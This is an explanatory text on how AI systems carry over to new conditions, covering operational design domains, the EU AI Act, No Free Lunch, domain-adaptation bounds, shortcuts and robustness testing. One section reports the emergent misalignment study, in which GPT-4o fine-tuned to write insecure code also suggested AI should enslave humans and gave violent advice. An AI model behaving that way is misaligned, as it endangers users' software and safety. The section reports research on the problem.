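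Listing a range for each parameter isn't enough, because some combinations of values within those ranges don't occur in real conditions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the taxonomy of an operational design domain (ODD), which lists the parameters and their ranges, from its ontology, which describes how the parameters depend on one another. For example, a car's smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Experts often find these dependencies very hard to write down, even when the ranges are easy.

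Next, the engineers have to show that their data cover the ODD. EASA lists the completeness and representativeness of training and test data among the main challenges for machine learning. Data are complete if they cover every part of the domain, and representative if each part appears about as often as it will in use. Representative data can still cover part of the domain poorly. If ten approaches in ten thousand are foggy, the data may reflect an airport's weather accurately, but engineers can learn very little about fog from them.

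In service, a monitor compares current conditions with the ODD, so that the system can alert the pilot or switch itself off when a parameter leaves its range. This works only for parameters that onboard instruments measure. If the ODD requires clearly painted runway markings but no instrument measures the paint's condition, nobody can enforce that requirement in flight. Like the chemists' distance check, the monitor also misses factors that nobody listed, so the network can misread a runway because of one of them while every listed parameter is in range.

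### Ten parameters, ten billion cells

If an ODD has ten parameters and engineers divide each into ten bins, there are 10^10 combinations, or cells. A million images can cover at most 0.01% of them. Flying for an hour in each cell would take more than a million years, and an eleventh parameter would multiply that time by ten.

Engineers can settle for testing less than every combination, but they should be clear about how much less. Ten images are enough to fill every bin of each parameter separately: one with all the parameters in their lowest bin, one with all of them in the second bin, and so on. Ten bar charts, one per parameter, would then show full coverage. Covering every pair of values is more demanding, since there are 45 pairs of parameters with 100 combinations each, but a suitable design needs only 121 images. If the network fails only when a low sun, a wet runway and a steep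 approach coincide, either set of images could miss that case.

Many of the ten billion cells represent practically impossible conditions, such as heavy snow at 35 °C, and need no data. But removing them requires specifying the dependencies between conditions, which experts find hard to write down. Drawing the smallest convex shape around the recorded conditions doesn't solve this either, because the shape can include conditions outside the ODD.

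Christensen and colleagues instead build the boundary from the records themselves. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point, and a new condition x gets an affinity to anchor i of

αᵢ(x) = exp(−dᵢ²/2),

where dᵢ is the distance from x to the anchor, measured in units of that anchor's width. The affinities then combine into

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)),

and x counts as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold.

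With two anchors, a condition that lies 1 width from one and 2 widths from the other has affinities of 0.61 and 0.14. These combine to 0.66, which puts the condition inside the boundary if the threshold is 0.5. A condition 3 widths from both anchors has a combined affinity of 0.02 and is outside. The researchers use held-out records to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes only a small, stated share of genuine conditions. If the data include conditions that engineers have ruled out, the method shrinks the most influential anchors until all of those conditions fall outside.

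This avoids the grid, since the ODD contains only what lies near a recorded condition. It also handles curved dependencies, and a regulator who reruns the procedure on the same data gets the same boundary. Christensen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the region's volume converges to the correct value. They tested the method on artificial data and on a real aviation case.

Data are still sparse across ten dimensions, though. The method sets the width of each anchor by the distance to its neighbours, so sparse data produce wide anchors, and the boundary then includes conditions for which there is little evidence. The boundary may also leave out rare but legitimate conditions that nobody recorded. Most importantly, a record proves only that a condition occurred, not that the network performed well in it, so engineers still have to test performance inside the boundary.

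### European law: bounding the purpose

According to the European Parliament's summary, *AI Act* (2025), the European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. For systems, the central term is "intended purpose", which means the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as set out in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents.

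Under this definition, the same software can carry different legal duties depending on its purpose. A program that sorts documents by topic has few duties. If its maker sells it to employers for filtering job applications, it is likely to count as high-risk, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The model and its inputs may be identical in both cases. Neither the chemists' distance check nor a monitor in an aircraft could detect the difference, because purpose depends on what people intend and what the documents state.

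The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the definitions of "intended purpose" and "general-purpose AI model" unchanged, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Intended purpose now matters more, because whether an AI system is a safety component of a product depends partly on whether it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Under the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider determines that purpose. But a provider can't avoid the category just by describing the purpose differently, because a component also counts if its failure would endanger health, safety or property. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

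General-purpose models need a different test because other companies build them into products with many purposes. The Act defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition does not specify how many tasks, how distinct they must be or how well the model must do them. Any count would also depend on how someone divides the tasks, just as counting three vans separately changed the comparison between two medical models.

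The European Commission, which enforces these rules, decided that a list of tasks was not feasible. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) instead use an indicative criterion that developers can check more easily. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and the like) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

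The threshold of 10^23 operations corresponds roughly to a model with a billion parameters and a large training set. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), so 10^23 operations would train a model of that size on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission singles out language because models trained to generate it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because it believes no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. The draft had set the threshold at 10^22, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smallest models it had used as examples, which academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

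Training computation is a first screen, but the range of tasks a model performs competently decides whether it is general-purpose. A speech-transcription model generates text and may have taken 10^24 operations to train, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The same goes for a model that only increases the resolution of images or only generates songs. Conversely, a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks competently.

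The European Commission itself calls training computation an imperfect proxy. A developer who finds a way to train the same model with half the operations could drop below the threshold without making the model any narrower. The Commission also treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation. Most fine-tuning takes far less, but it can considerably change which tasks a model does well.

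### When a model accepts any text

A language model will accept a legal contract, a poem or a list of symptoms. Limits on the length or language of its inputs would do very little to show where it works, and measuring distance from the training data helps little when nobody outside the developer knows what those data were. It is hard even to start writing an operational design domain for the bare model, because no agreed set of parameters describes every possible request, and so there is no grid of cells to count.

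The purpose of a request is often unclear from its text. For example, a teacher preparing a lesson on writing CVs and an employer deciding whom to interview might both ask for a list of ten job applicants' strengths.

Lawyers disagree about who sets the purpose in such cases. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a general-purpose system does, because the user decides what to do with it, and that a user who chooses a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's duties. The Act's own definition implies that the provider sets the purpose. So does the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system as intended for those uses too, especially where they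 are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service would not help a provider that advertises the system for them.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If a provider has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, an employer who uses the system to choose candidates has changed its intended purpose and may have to meet the provider's obligations under the Act. If the provider has excluded nothing, the draft makes the provider responsible. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. But under the Commission's approach, a provider who sets no limits gets the widest intended purpose, even if few of the uses it covers have been tested, so the legal boundary can be wider than the range of uses in which the system is known to work.

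Engineers can get a firmer boundary by restricting the deployed system instead of the model. A hospital might put a language model behind software that sends it only discharge letters from two wards, all in one language, and shows each summary to the doctor who wrote the letter. Engineers can then list the conditions of use, collect data for each one and monitor the inputs, and the design makes the purpose plain. The hospital can also require a fresh test before another site adopts the system, and allow the model to return no summary for letters it is likely to get wrong. These limits apply only to the hospital's system, so if another company uses the same model in its product, that product needs a new boundary and the company has to supply the evidence for it.

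## What decides whether a method carries over to new conditions?

A method carries over if the old and new conditions share some regularity and the method relies on it. A model trained at one hospital may fail at another because the two have little in common, or because, although they have plenty in common, the model relies on something found only at the first.

### What the No Free Lunch theorems average over

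The No Free Lunch theorems describe the extreme situation in which the cases a method has seen are unrelated to the ones it will meet. David Wolpert proved the best-known version for machine learning in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). It measures error only on cases that were absent from the training data. Loosely, if every possible way of labelling the cases is given the same weight, then for any two algorithms A and B, there are as many problems on which A has the lower expected error as problems on which B does.

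Suppose a disease depends on two yes-or-no signs, fever and cough, so there are four types of patient. In the training data, patients with neither sign are healthy and patients with both are ill. Nobody in the data has just one sign, so four different rules fit it. Algorithm A assumes that one sign is enough for illness, and algorithm B assumes that illness requires both.

| True rule | Fever only | Cough only | A's correct answers | B's correct answers |
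|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs needed | healthy | healthy | 0 | 2 |
| Fever decides | ill | healthy | 1 | 1 |
| Cough decides | healthy | ill | 1 | 1 |
| Either sign is enough | ill | ill | 2 | 0 |
| Average | | | 1 | 1 |

Both algorithms get half of the unseen patients right on average, the same as flipping a coin. An algorithm that uses only fever would score 1, 2, 0 and 1, so it also averages 1.

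*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general case by counting. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs in the training data, k^(n−m) rules fit the data. For any unseen input, each label is correct under k^(n−m−1) of those rules, so any prediction an algorithm makes for that input is correct under one in k of them.

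Developers often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, which means holding back parts of the training data, testing each candidate on them and keeping the best. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that a scientist who kept the worst candidate instead would do just as well, averaged over all problems. Nobody would work that way, but the reason has to come from a belief about which problems actually come up, not from the mathematics alone.

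### Why some methods work widely anyway

The average includes problems that nobody faces. With 20 yes-or-no signs there are 1,048,576 types of patient, so a rule for the disease can be written as a string of that many zeros and ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) cites a standard result that at most two in a million such strings have a description even 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Nearly all the rules in the average therefore have no pattern, and knowing that one type of patient is ill gives no information about any other type. Doctors couldn't diagnose such a disease either, unless they had already seen the same combination of signs.

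Goldblum and colleagues found that the labels in real datasets are usually far from random. They used trained networks to compress the labels, and on most of the tables they tried, the compressed labels took up far less space than a plain list. They also rearranged tables about advertising clicks and airline delays as images and fed them to networks designed for computer vision. The tables have no spatial structure, but the networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. Language models with random parameters also assigned higher probability to simple continuations of number sequences. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible algorithm with a bias towards simple rules can handle many unrelated problems, and they reject the common argument from No Free Lunch that every problem needs a specialised algorithm.

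Wolpert had already pointed out that showing real problems are not spread evenly over all possible ones does not justify any particular algorithm, since the unevenness might favour a different one. He derives a formula in which an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems it is applied to. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that a free lunch exists if simpler problems get more weight, but that weighting is an assumption about the world.

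Experience cannot prove the assumption, because the counting argument also applies to whole problems. Ebtekar and colleagues show that after any number of solved problems, every possible next problem is still consistent with the record. This is the problem of induction. It applies equally to the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, so it gives a hospital no more reason to distrust a network than to distrust its doctors.

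For practical purposes, *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) has a better phrase, "inexpensive lunches". The structure is already in the data, but the algorithm needs training examples to find it. Sometimes there are too few examples, and a general preference for simplicity isn't enough to settle on a rule. All four rules about fever and cough are simple, so choosing between them requires either a patient with only one of the two signs or some knowledge of the disease.

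### A limit on the error at a second hospital

No Free Lunch concerns algorithms that start afresh on each problem. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives an upper limit on the error of a model that is trained in one environment and used in another. The limit applies to decisions between two options, such as ill or healthy.

Let S be the source hospital, where the model h was trained, and T the target hospital, where it will be used. R_S(h) and R_T(h) are the model's error rates there. D_S(g, g′) is the share of cases at S on which two models g and g′ give different answers, and D_T(g, g′) is the same share at T. Let H be the class of models that training could have produced. The limit needs two more quantities:

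- The divergence d is twice the largest gap between D_S(g, g′) and D_T(g, g′) for any pair of models in H.
- The best joint predictor h* is the model in H with the lowest total error at the two hospitals, and λ = R_S(h*) + R_T(h*) is that total.

The derivation takes three steps:

R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + D_T(h, h*)

≤ R_T(h*) + D_S(h, h*) + ½d

≤ R_T(h*) + R_S(h*) + R_S(h) + ½d = R_S(h) + ½d + λ.

The first line holds because whenever h is wrong at the target, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. The next line uses the definition of d to replace disagreement at the target with disagreement at the source. The last line holds because when two models disagree about a yes-or-no label, one of them must be wrong.

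Suppose the model has an error of 5% at the source, the divergence is 0.30, and the best joint predictor is wrong on 1% of cases at each hospital, so λ = 0.02. Then

R_T(h) ≤ 0.05 + ½(0.30) + 0.02 = 0.22.

The model is wrong on at most 22% of the new hospital's cases. This is an upper bound, so the actual error rate may be far lower.

A developer can estimate the source error from labelled cases at the source hospital. Estimating the divergence needs only unlabelled images from both hospitals and a classifier that separates the two sets. (Strictly, the classifier must mark the cases on which some pair of models in H disagrees.) If the best such classifier misclassifies 42.5% of each hospital's images, the divergence is 2 × (1 − (0.425 + 0.425)) = 0.30.

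Estimating λ requires labels from the target. If the two hospitals have identical images but label 10% of them differently, the divergence is zero, and no test on unlabelled images can detect the disagreement. But any model must be wrong about each disputed image at one of the hospitals, so λ is at least 0.10.

A few target labels help a lot. Ben-David and colleagues also study training that weights target errors by α and source errors by 1 − α. This weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). With the numbers above, α = 0.5 cuts the possible gap from 0.17 to 0.085. But a small sample of target cases is noisy, so the best α depends on how many there are.

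The limit is rarely useful as a number for modern networks. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports tests of ten foundation models for pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope. In nine of them, the model's internal features revealed which medical centre a slide came from with 93–99% accuracy. If a classifier of the right kind could separate two hospitals' images 95% of the time, the divergence would be at least 1.8 and the limit on the error would exceed 90%. The full theorem adds an allowance for estimating the divergence from a sample. With 10,000 unlabelled images per hospital and a class of models much simpler than any modern network (a VC dimension, the standard measure of flexibility, of 10), that allowance alone is more than 0.5 at 95% confidence. The derivation is useful mainly because it separates the ways a move to new conditions can go wrong.

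Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm without target labels can guarantee success unless it can assume that both d and λ are small. Both assumptions are still needed even if each image is known to have the same correct label at both hospitals (covariate shift).

One example from this work can be restated as a blood test. Every patient at the source hospital is healthy and has an odd reading, while every patient at the target hospital is ill and has an even one. The rule "even means ill" holds at both hospitals, but the readings cover the same range, so a cut-off can barely separate one hospital's readings from the other's. A cut-off model trained at the source classifies everyone as healthy and is wrong about nearly everyone at the target. No real blood test behaves like this, but the example shows that unlabelled data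 may give no warning of such a failure. The same work shows that reweighting the source cases to resemble the target's, a popular remedy, can greatly increase the error.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

In the derivation, the trained model and the best joint predictor may agree on almost all source cases but far fewer target cases. This happens when the model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training environments but not elsewhere.

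*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* reports that, during the COVID-19 pandemic, models for chest X-rays picked up on the font of a hospital's annotations, chest drains, and whether the patient had been lying down for a portable scan, as very sick patients often are.

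Those networks are now outdated, but foundation models still have the problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) traced mistakes about cancer type to images of other cancer types from the same medical centre. The models encode the centre more clearly than the cancer. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) found that the centre's traces go beyond differences in staining. It attributes them to self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled images and so gets no indication of which features matter medically. A model trained on pathological descriptions as well as images was less affected. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* notes that such traces do most damage when they correlate with the disease labels in the training data. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that false associations in language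 models' training text lead to confident, consistent errors that persist as the models get larger.

The skin-cancer network was working as trained when it used the ink. Ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate model on the training data has to use the ink. Removing it lowers the score on test data from the same source but improves the model everywhere else.

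D'Amour and colleagues are more concerned with a different failure, which they call underspecification. A training algorithm is underspecified if it could return many models that score equally well on test data from the training environment. Suppose every lesion with ink around it also had an irregular edge, and no other lesion did. A model that relies on ink and one that relies on edges would then get identical scores, and training could produce either one, depending on something arbitrary such as the random numbers that set the network's starting parameters.

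To check whether this happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues retrained models using production-grade pipelines for images, medical scans, language and health records. They varied only such arbitrary choices, then tested the models under changed conditions. Models with equivalent scores under the original conditions behaved differently under the new ones. If the new conditions had simply been harder, all the models should have got worse by similar amounts.

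That experiment is from 2020 and cannot show how much current models vary, but its reasoning applies to any kind of network. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent, and that choosing among equally good models requires information from outside the training task. If one of those models is sound, choosing it does not reduce performance under the original conditions.

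### Training on more environments

Training on varied data can keep a model from relying on a shortcut. In an invented example, hospital A uses its portable scanner for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. A rule that labels portable scans "ill" and all others "healthy" is wrong 10% of the time there. A rule that looks for a shadow on the lung is wrong 15% of the time, so training on A's data alone favours the scanner rule. Hospital B uses its portable scanner for half of the patients in each group, which makes the scanner rule useless there, so adding B's data to the training set can favour the shadow rule instead.

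| Rule | Error at A | Error at B | Error if A supplies 50% of the data | Error if A supplies 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the scanner | 10% | 50% | 30% | 12% |
| Go by the shadow | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Scanner at A, shadow at B | 10% | 15% | 12.5% | 10.25% |

With equal amounts of data from each hospital, the shadow rule easily beats the scanner rule. But if A supplies 95% of the images, the scanner rule wins again, with 12% error against 15%. The two rules tie when A supplies 87.5%. Adding a small sample from a second hospital may therefore not change which rule wins.

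The bottom row is a more serious problem. A network that can recognise the hospital can keep the shortcut for A and use the shadow only at B, which gives it the lowest error in either mixture. The pathology models show that networks can easily recognise the hospital. Such a network would fail at a third hospital whose images resemble A's but which uses its portable scanner differently.

D'Amour and colleagues cite several methods that compare the environments instead of pooling them, and keep only features that have the same relation to the label in every environment. In the example, such a method would drop the scanner and keep the shadow. But it can't detect a shortcut that works equally well in every training hospital. If hospitals A, B and a hundred others all use portable scanners mainly for the very ill, comparing them won't show that the scanner is irrelevant to the disease.

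Adding a new environment to the training data can introduce a shortcut. When Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, the hospital itself became a shortcut because disease prevalence differed between the two. Balancing prevalence across the hospitals would have removed that cue. Environments can also interfere with one another during training even when no shortcut is involved.

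Training large models on more data seems to help them carry over to new conditions, but not completely. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* summarises an analysis of 20 pathology foundation models in which robustness to differences between medical centres ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. Robustness correlated with the amount of training data (0.69), but larger collections probably also come from more places, so the correlation does not show whether quantity or variety made the difference. Standardising the colours of the slides and correcting the models' features for the centre still left some drop in performance.

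### From mathematics to conversation and back

Reinforcement learning allows cleaner experiments on transfer because researchers can train copies of one language model on different kinds of task and compare them. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where and What to Reward?* with Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant.

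Each copy trained on 5,000 prompts with the same optimiser. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from the web (mostly about science and engineering) or open-ended chat. The reward came either from a verifier, which compares the final answer with a known one, or from a reward model, which is trained on human preferences and scores the whole response. Varying the prompts and the reward separately matters because developers usually change them together, using verifiers for mathematics and reward models for chat.

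The table shows percentages of correct answers in mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA). AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure open-ended conversation by how often a language model judge prefers the model's response to a reference response.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
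| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 45.5 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier carried over partly to conversation, raising the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%. More training of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap to the chat-trained model, since General-Reasoner-4B trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts and reached only 30.3%. Training on chat carried over almost completely to mathematics and coding. The chat-trained model never saw a reference answer, yet it came within a point of the mathematics-trained model on both MATH500 and HumanEval. However, the model trained on web questions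 with a verifier did worse at graduate-level science than the base model.

The pattern held for a model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 81.0% on MATH500 after chat training and 82.4% after training on mathematics with a verifier. On AlpacaEval, it scored 63.6% and 35.6%, respectively.

Training on only a thousand chat prompts raised the MATH500 score from 71.6% to 76.4%, which suggests that it mostly brought out abilities the model already had from pretraining rather than teaching it mathematics. Yin and colleagues add that a strong reward model may itself favour correct reasoning. The conversation scores also depend on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, the chat-trained model's lead on AlpacaEval over the models trained with verifiers shrank from 26–31 points to 10.5–13, although the order stayed the same. These results come from small models giving single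 responses without extended reasoning, so they may not hold for large models that work as agents.

Results for code depend on the task the model is given. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, one on mathematics and one on code, to pick the best of several candidate solutions. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, selection by the untrained model gave 34.7% accuracy. Training on code raised this to 36.8%, and training on mathematics raised it nearly as much, to 36.5%. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, training on mathematics raised accuracy from 48.8% to 65.0%, while training on code raised it about half as much, to 57.1%. On another mathematics competition, HMMT 2025, training on code did not help.

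Toshniwal and colleagues describe this as asymmetric transfer in favour of mathematics, which is right if transfer is measured as a share of the gain from training on the target subject. But code training improved AIME scores by 8.3 percentage points, while mathematics training improved programming scores by only 1.7, because neither kind of training improved programming much.

Training on games may carry over to new problems as well as training on mathematics or programming does. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 text-based games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems, then tested each copy on 3,100 new reasoning problems of 31 types. The base model solved 56.0%, the copy trained on programming 59.0%, the one trained on mathematics 62.3% and the one trained on games 63.5%.

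The game-trained copy leads the mathematics-trained copy by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.0. That interval accounts for the choice of test problems but not for random variation between training runs. If training is underspecified, another run with different random numbers might reverse a lead this small. The reasoning problems also include games, which may favour the game-trained copy. On MathArena, a collection of mathematics competitions, and SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, the changes were inconclusive.

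None of these three experiments trained a model on code and then tested it in open-ended conversation.

### When a narrow lesson spreads too far

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Nature* in January 2026 that it can be harmful when training carries over widely, though developers usually want it to carry over as widely as possible. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks so that it would write code with security holes. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's press release about the work, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

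The fine-tuned model also behaved badly on matters unrelated to programming. On a selected set of such questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they went against what its developers and users would want, compared with 0% for the original model. Because the questions were selected, the 20% doesn't measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. The model suggested that AI should enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts, and it sometimes gave violent advice in other answers. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They also found it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, so it isn't specific to one developer's training.

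How the behaviour spreads is still unclear. Betley and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces bad behaviour in general. Underspecification may help explain this, because the 6,000 tasks fit both a narrow lesson, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "do harm when asked for help". All the tasks concern code, so nothing in them penalises the broad lesson. For the same reason, a developer who tested the fine-tuned model only on programming would have found the security holes but missed the bad behaviour in other tasks.

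## How is performance outside the training conditions tested?

A model that relies on a shortcut can appear to work well until someone tests it where the shortcut fails. Testers can do this by holding back data from one environment during training, collecting new data, altering existing data, or trying the model at a site that wasn't involved in building it. These tests support different claims, and all of them are harder to interpret if the "new" conditions already appeared in the model's pretraining data.

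### Leaving one environment out

PACS is a collection of labelled images that shows the same kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In a leave-one-domain-out test (researchers in this field usually call an environment a "domain"), a developer trains a model on three of the styles and tests it on the fourth, then repeats the process until each style has been used for testing. Each round produces a new model, so the average score describes the training algorithm rather than any single model.

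*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which runs this test on seven image collections. The paper compares nine algorithms, using 45,900 trained networks. Eight of the algorithms use a special technique for coping with new domains. The ninth, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), just pools the training data and minimises the average loss, and it did at least as well as the other eight.

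Earlier papers reported better results for the special techniques, which *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes largely to inconsistent test procedures. Some papers never explained how they chose an algorithm's settings, such as how fast it learns, and may have kept whichever settings scored best on the held-out style. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that every such rule contains an assumption. Choosing settings on spare images from the training styles assumes that the new style resembles them. Holding back another training style to choose settings assumes that all the styles are random draws from one larger population.

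A good score shows that the algorithm can handle changes like those between its training domains. It is weak evidence about any other kind of change, such as a new camera, and it comes from only a handful of domains. The average can also hide a low score on one domain. The table gives accuracies on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, for ERM and for the best previously published algorithm.

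| Held-out collection | Earlier algorithm | ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 95.5% | 97.6% |
| LabelMe | 67.6% | 63.3% |
| SUN09 | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| VOC2007 | 71.1% | 76.4% |
| Average | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Worst domain | 67.6% | 63.3% |

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) scores higher on average but more than four points lower in the worst domain. Most benchmarks report the average, according to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The main exceptions are tests of groups within a population, where a model may do well overall while doing poorly on a minority.

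### New photographs of familiar things

A natural shift comes from data collected separately and left unaltered. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers trained for ImageNet's categories on several such datasets. One of them, ImageNetV2, was built by repeating the procedure that produced the original test images. People do about equally well on the old and new images, so bad labels or unrecognizable pictures can't explain a model's lower score on the new ones.

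With a natural shift, testers don't have to guess how conditions might differ. But a good score shows only that a model works on one particular new collection, and because many things change at once, a bad score doesn't show which change caused it. Yu and colleagues also doubt whether dividing data by source or by a recorded attribute reproduces the shifts that models face in use. They describe WILDS, a benchmark of ten tasks that include satellite pictures and medical images, as one of the broadest attempts at this kind of testing.

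Scores also depend on how testers pick the images. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, got wrong, so a very low score on it is partly a result of that selection. Models weaker than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance, while among stronger models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A.

### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure of robustness is the absolute drop, which is accuracy on the ordinary test minus accuracy on the shifted one. This measure can be misleading. In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A falls from 80% to 75% and model B from 90% to 76%. A's drop is much smaller, but B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted test.

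To separate robustness from general accuracy, they ask how an ordinary model with the same starting accuracy would have done. They plot the two accuracies for 78 standard models and fit a line, β, that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above or below that line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one.

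Suppose the shift halves the odds of a right answer for ordinary models. (The fitted line is straight when accuracies are plotted as log-odds, and halving the odds gives one such line.) A model that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%.

| | Model A | Model B |
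|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 80% | 90% |
| Shifted test | 75% | 76% |
| Absolute drop | 5 points | 14 points |
| Expected on the shifted test | 66.7% | 81.8% |
| Effective robustness | +8.3 points | −5.8 points |

So A has some quality that ordinary models lack, and B lacks something they have. This helps a researcher decide which training technique to develop further, but B is still the better choice for a customer who only cares about performance under the shifted conditions.

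A technique can score well on effective robustness while making a model less accurate. Some of the classifiers had trained on images altered to fool them. On a test that takes the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But the ResNet-50 versions averaged 8.5 points lower accuracy on that test than the same network trained without the altered images. Taori and colleagues call this second comparison relative robustness, and they want a technique to be positive on both measures.

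Models' ordinary accuracy predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and most techniques meant to improve robustness left models at the predicted accuracy. Training on much more data was the main exception, though the gains were small and uneven. The best such model reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, while another, trained on 300 million images, scored slightly below its predicted accuracy.

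Raising ordinary accuracy does not always make a model more robust. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found groups of related images within widely used test sets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. The method searches for such groups, so it is expected to find a few, but some contained more than half of the test set, which is surprising. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks leave out the harmful changes in shortcuts that they are meant to test. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that with enough wrong labels in the training data, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy on shifted data.

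### Turning up the snow

Synthetic shifts let testers control how much an image changes, which natural shifts don't. Testers can add measured amounts of noise, blur or fog to an existing image, or have a generator produce the change. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet categories, then applied 14 changes at five strengths. Six of the changes were kinds of bad weather, such as snow and sandstorms, and eight were styles, such as cartoons and tattoos. They tested more than 40 classifiers.

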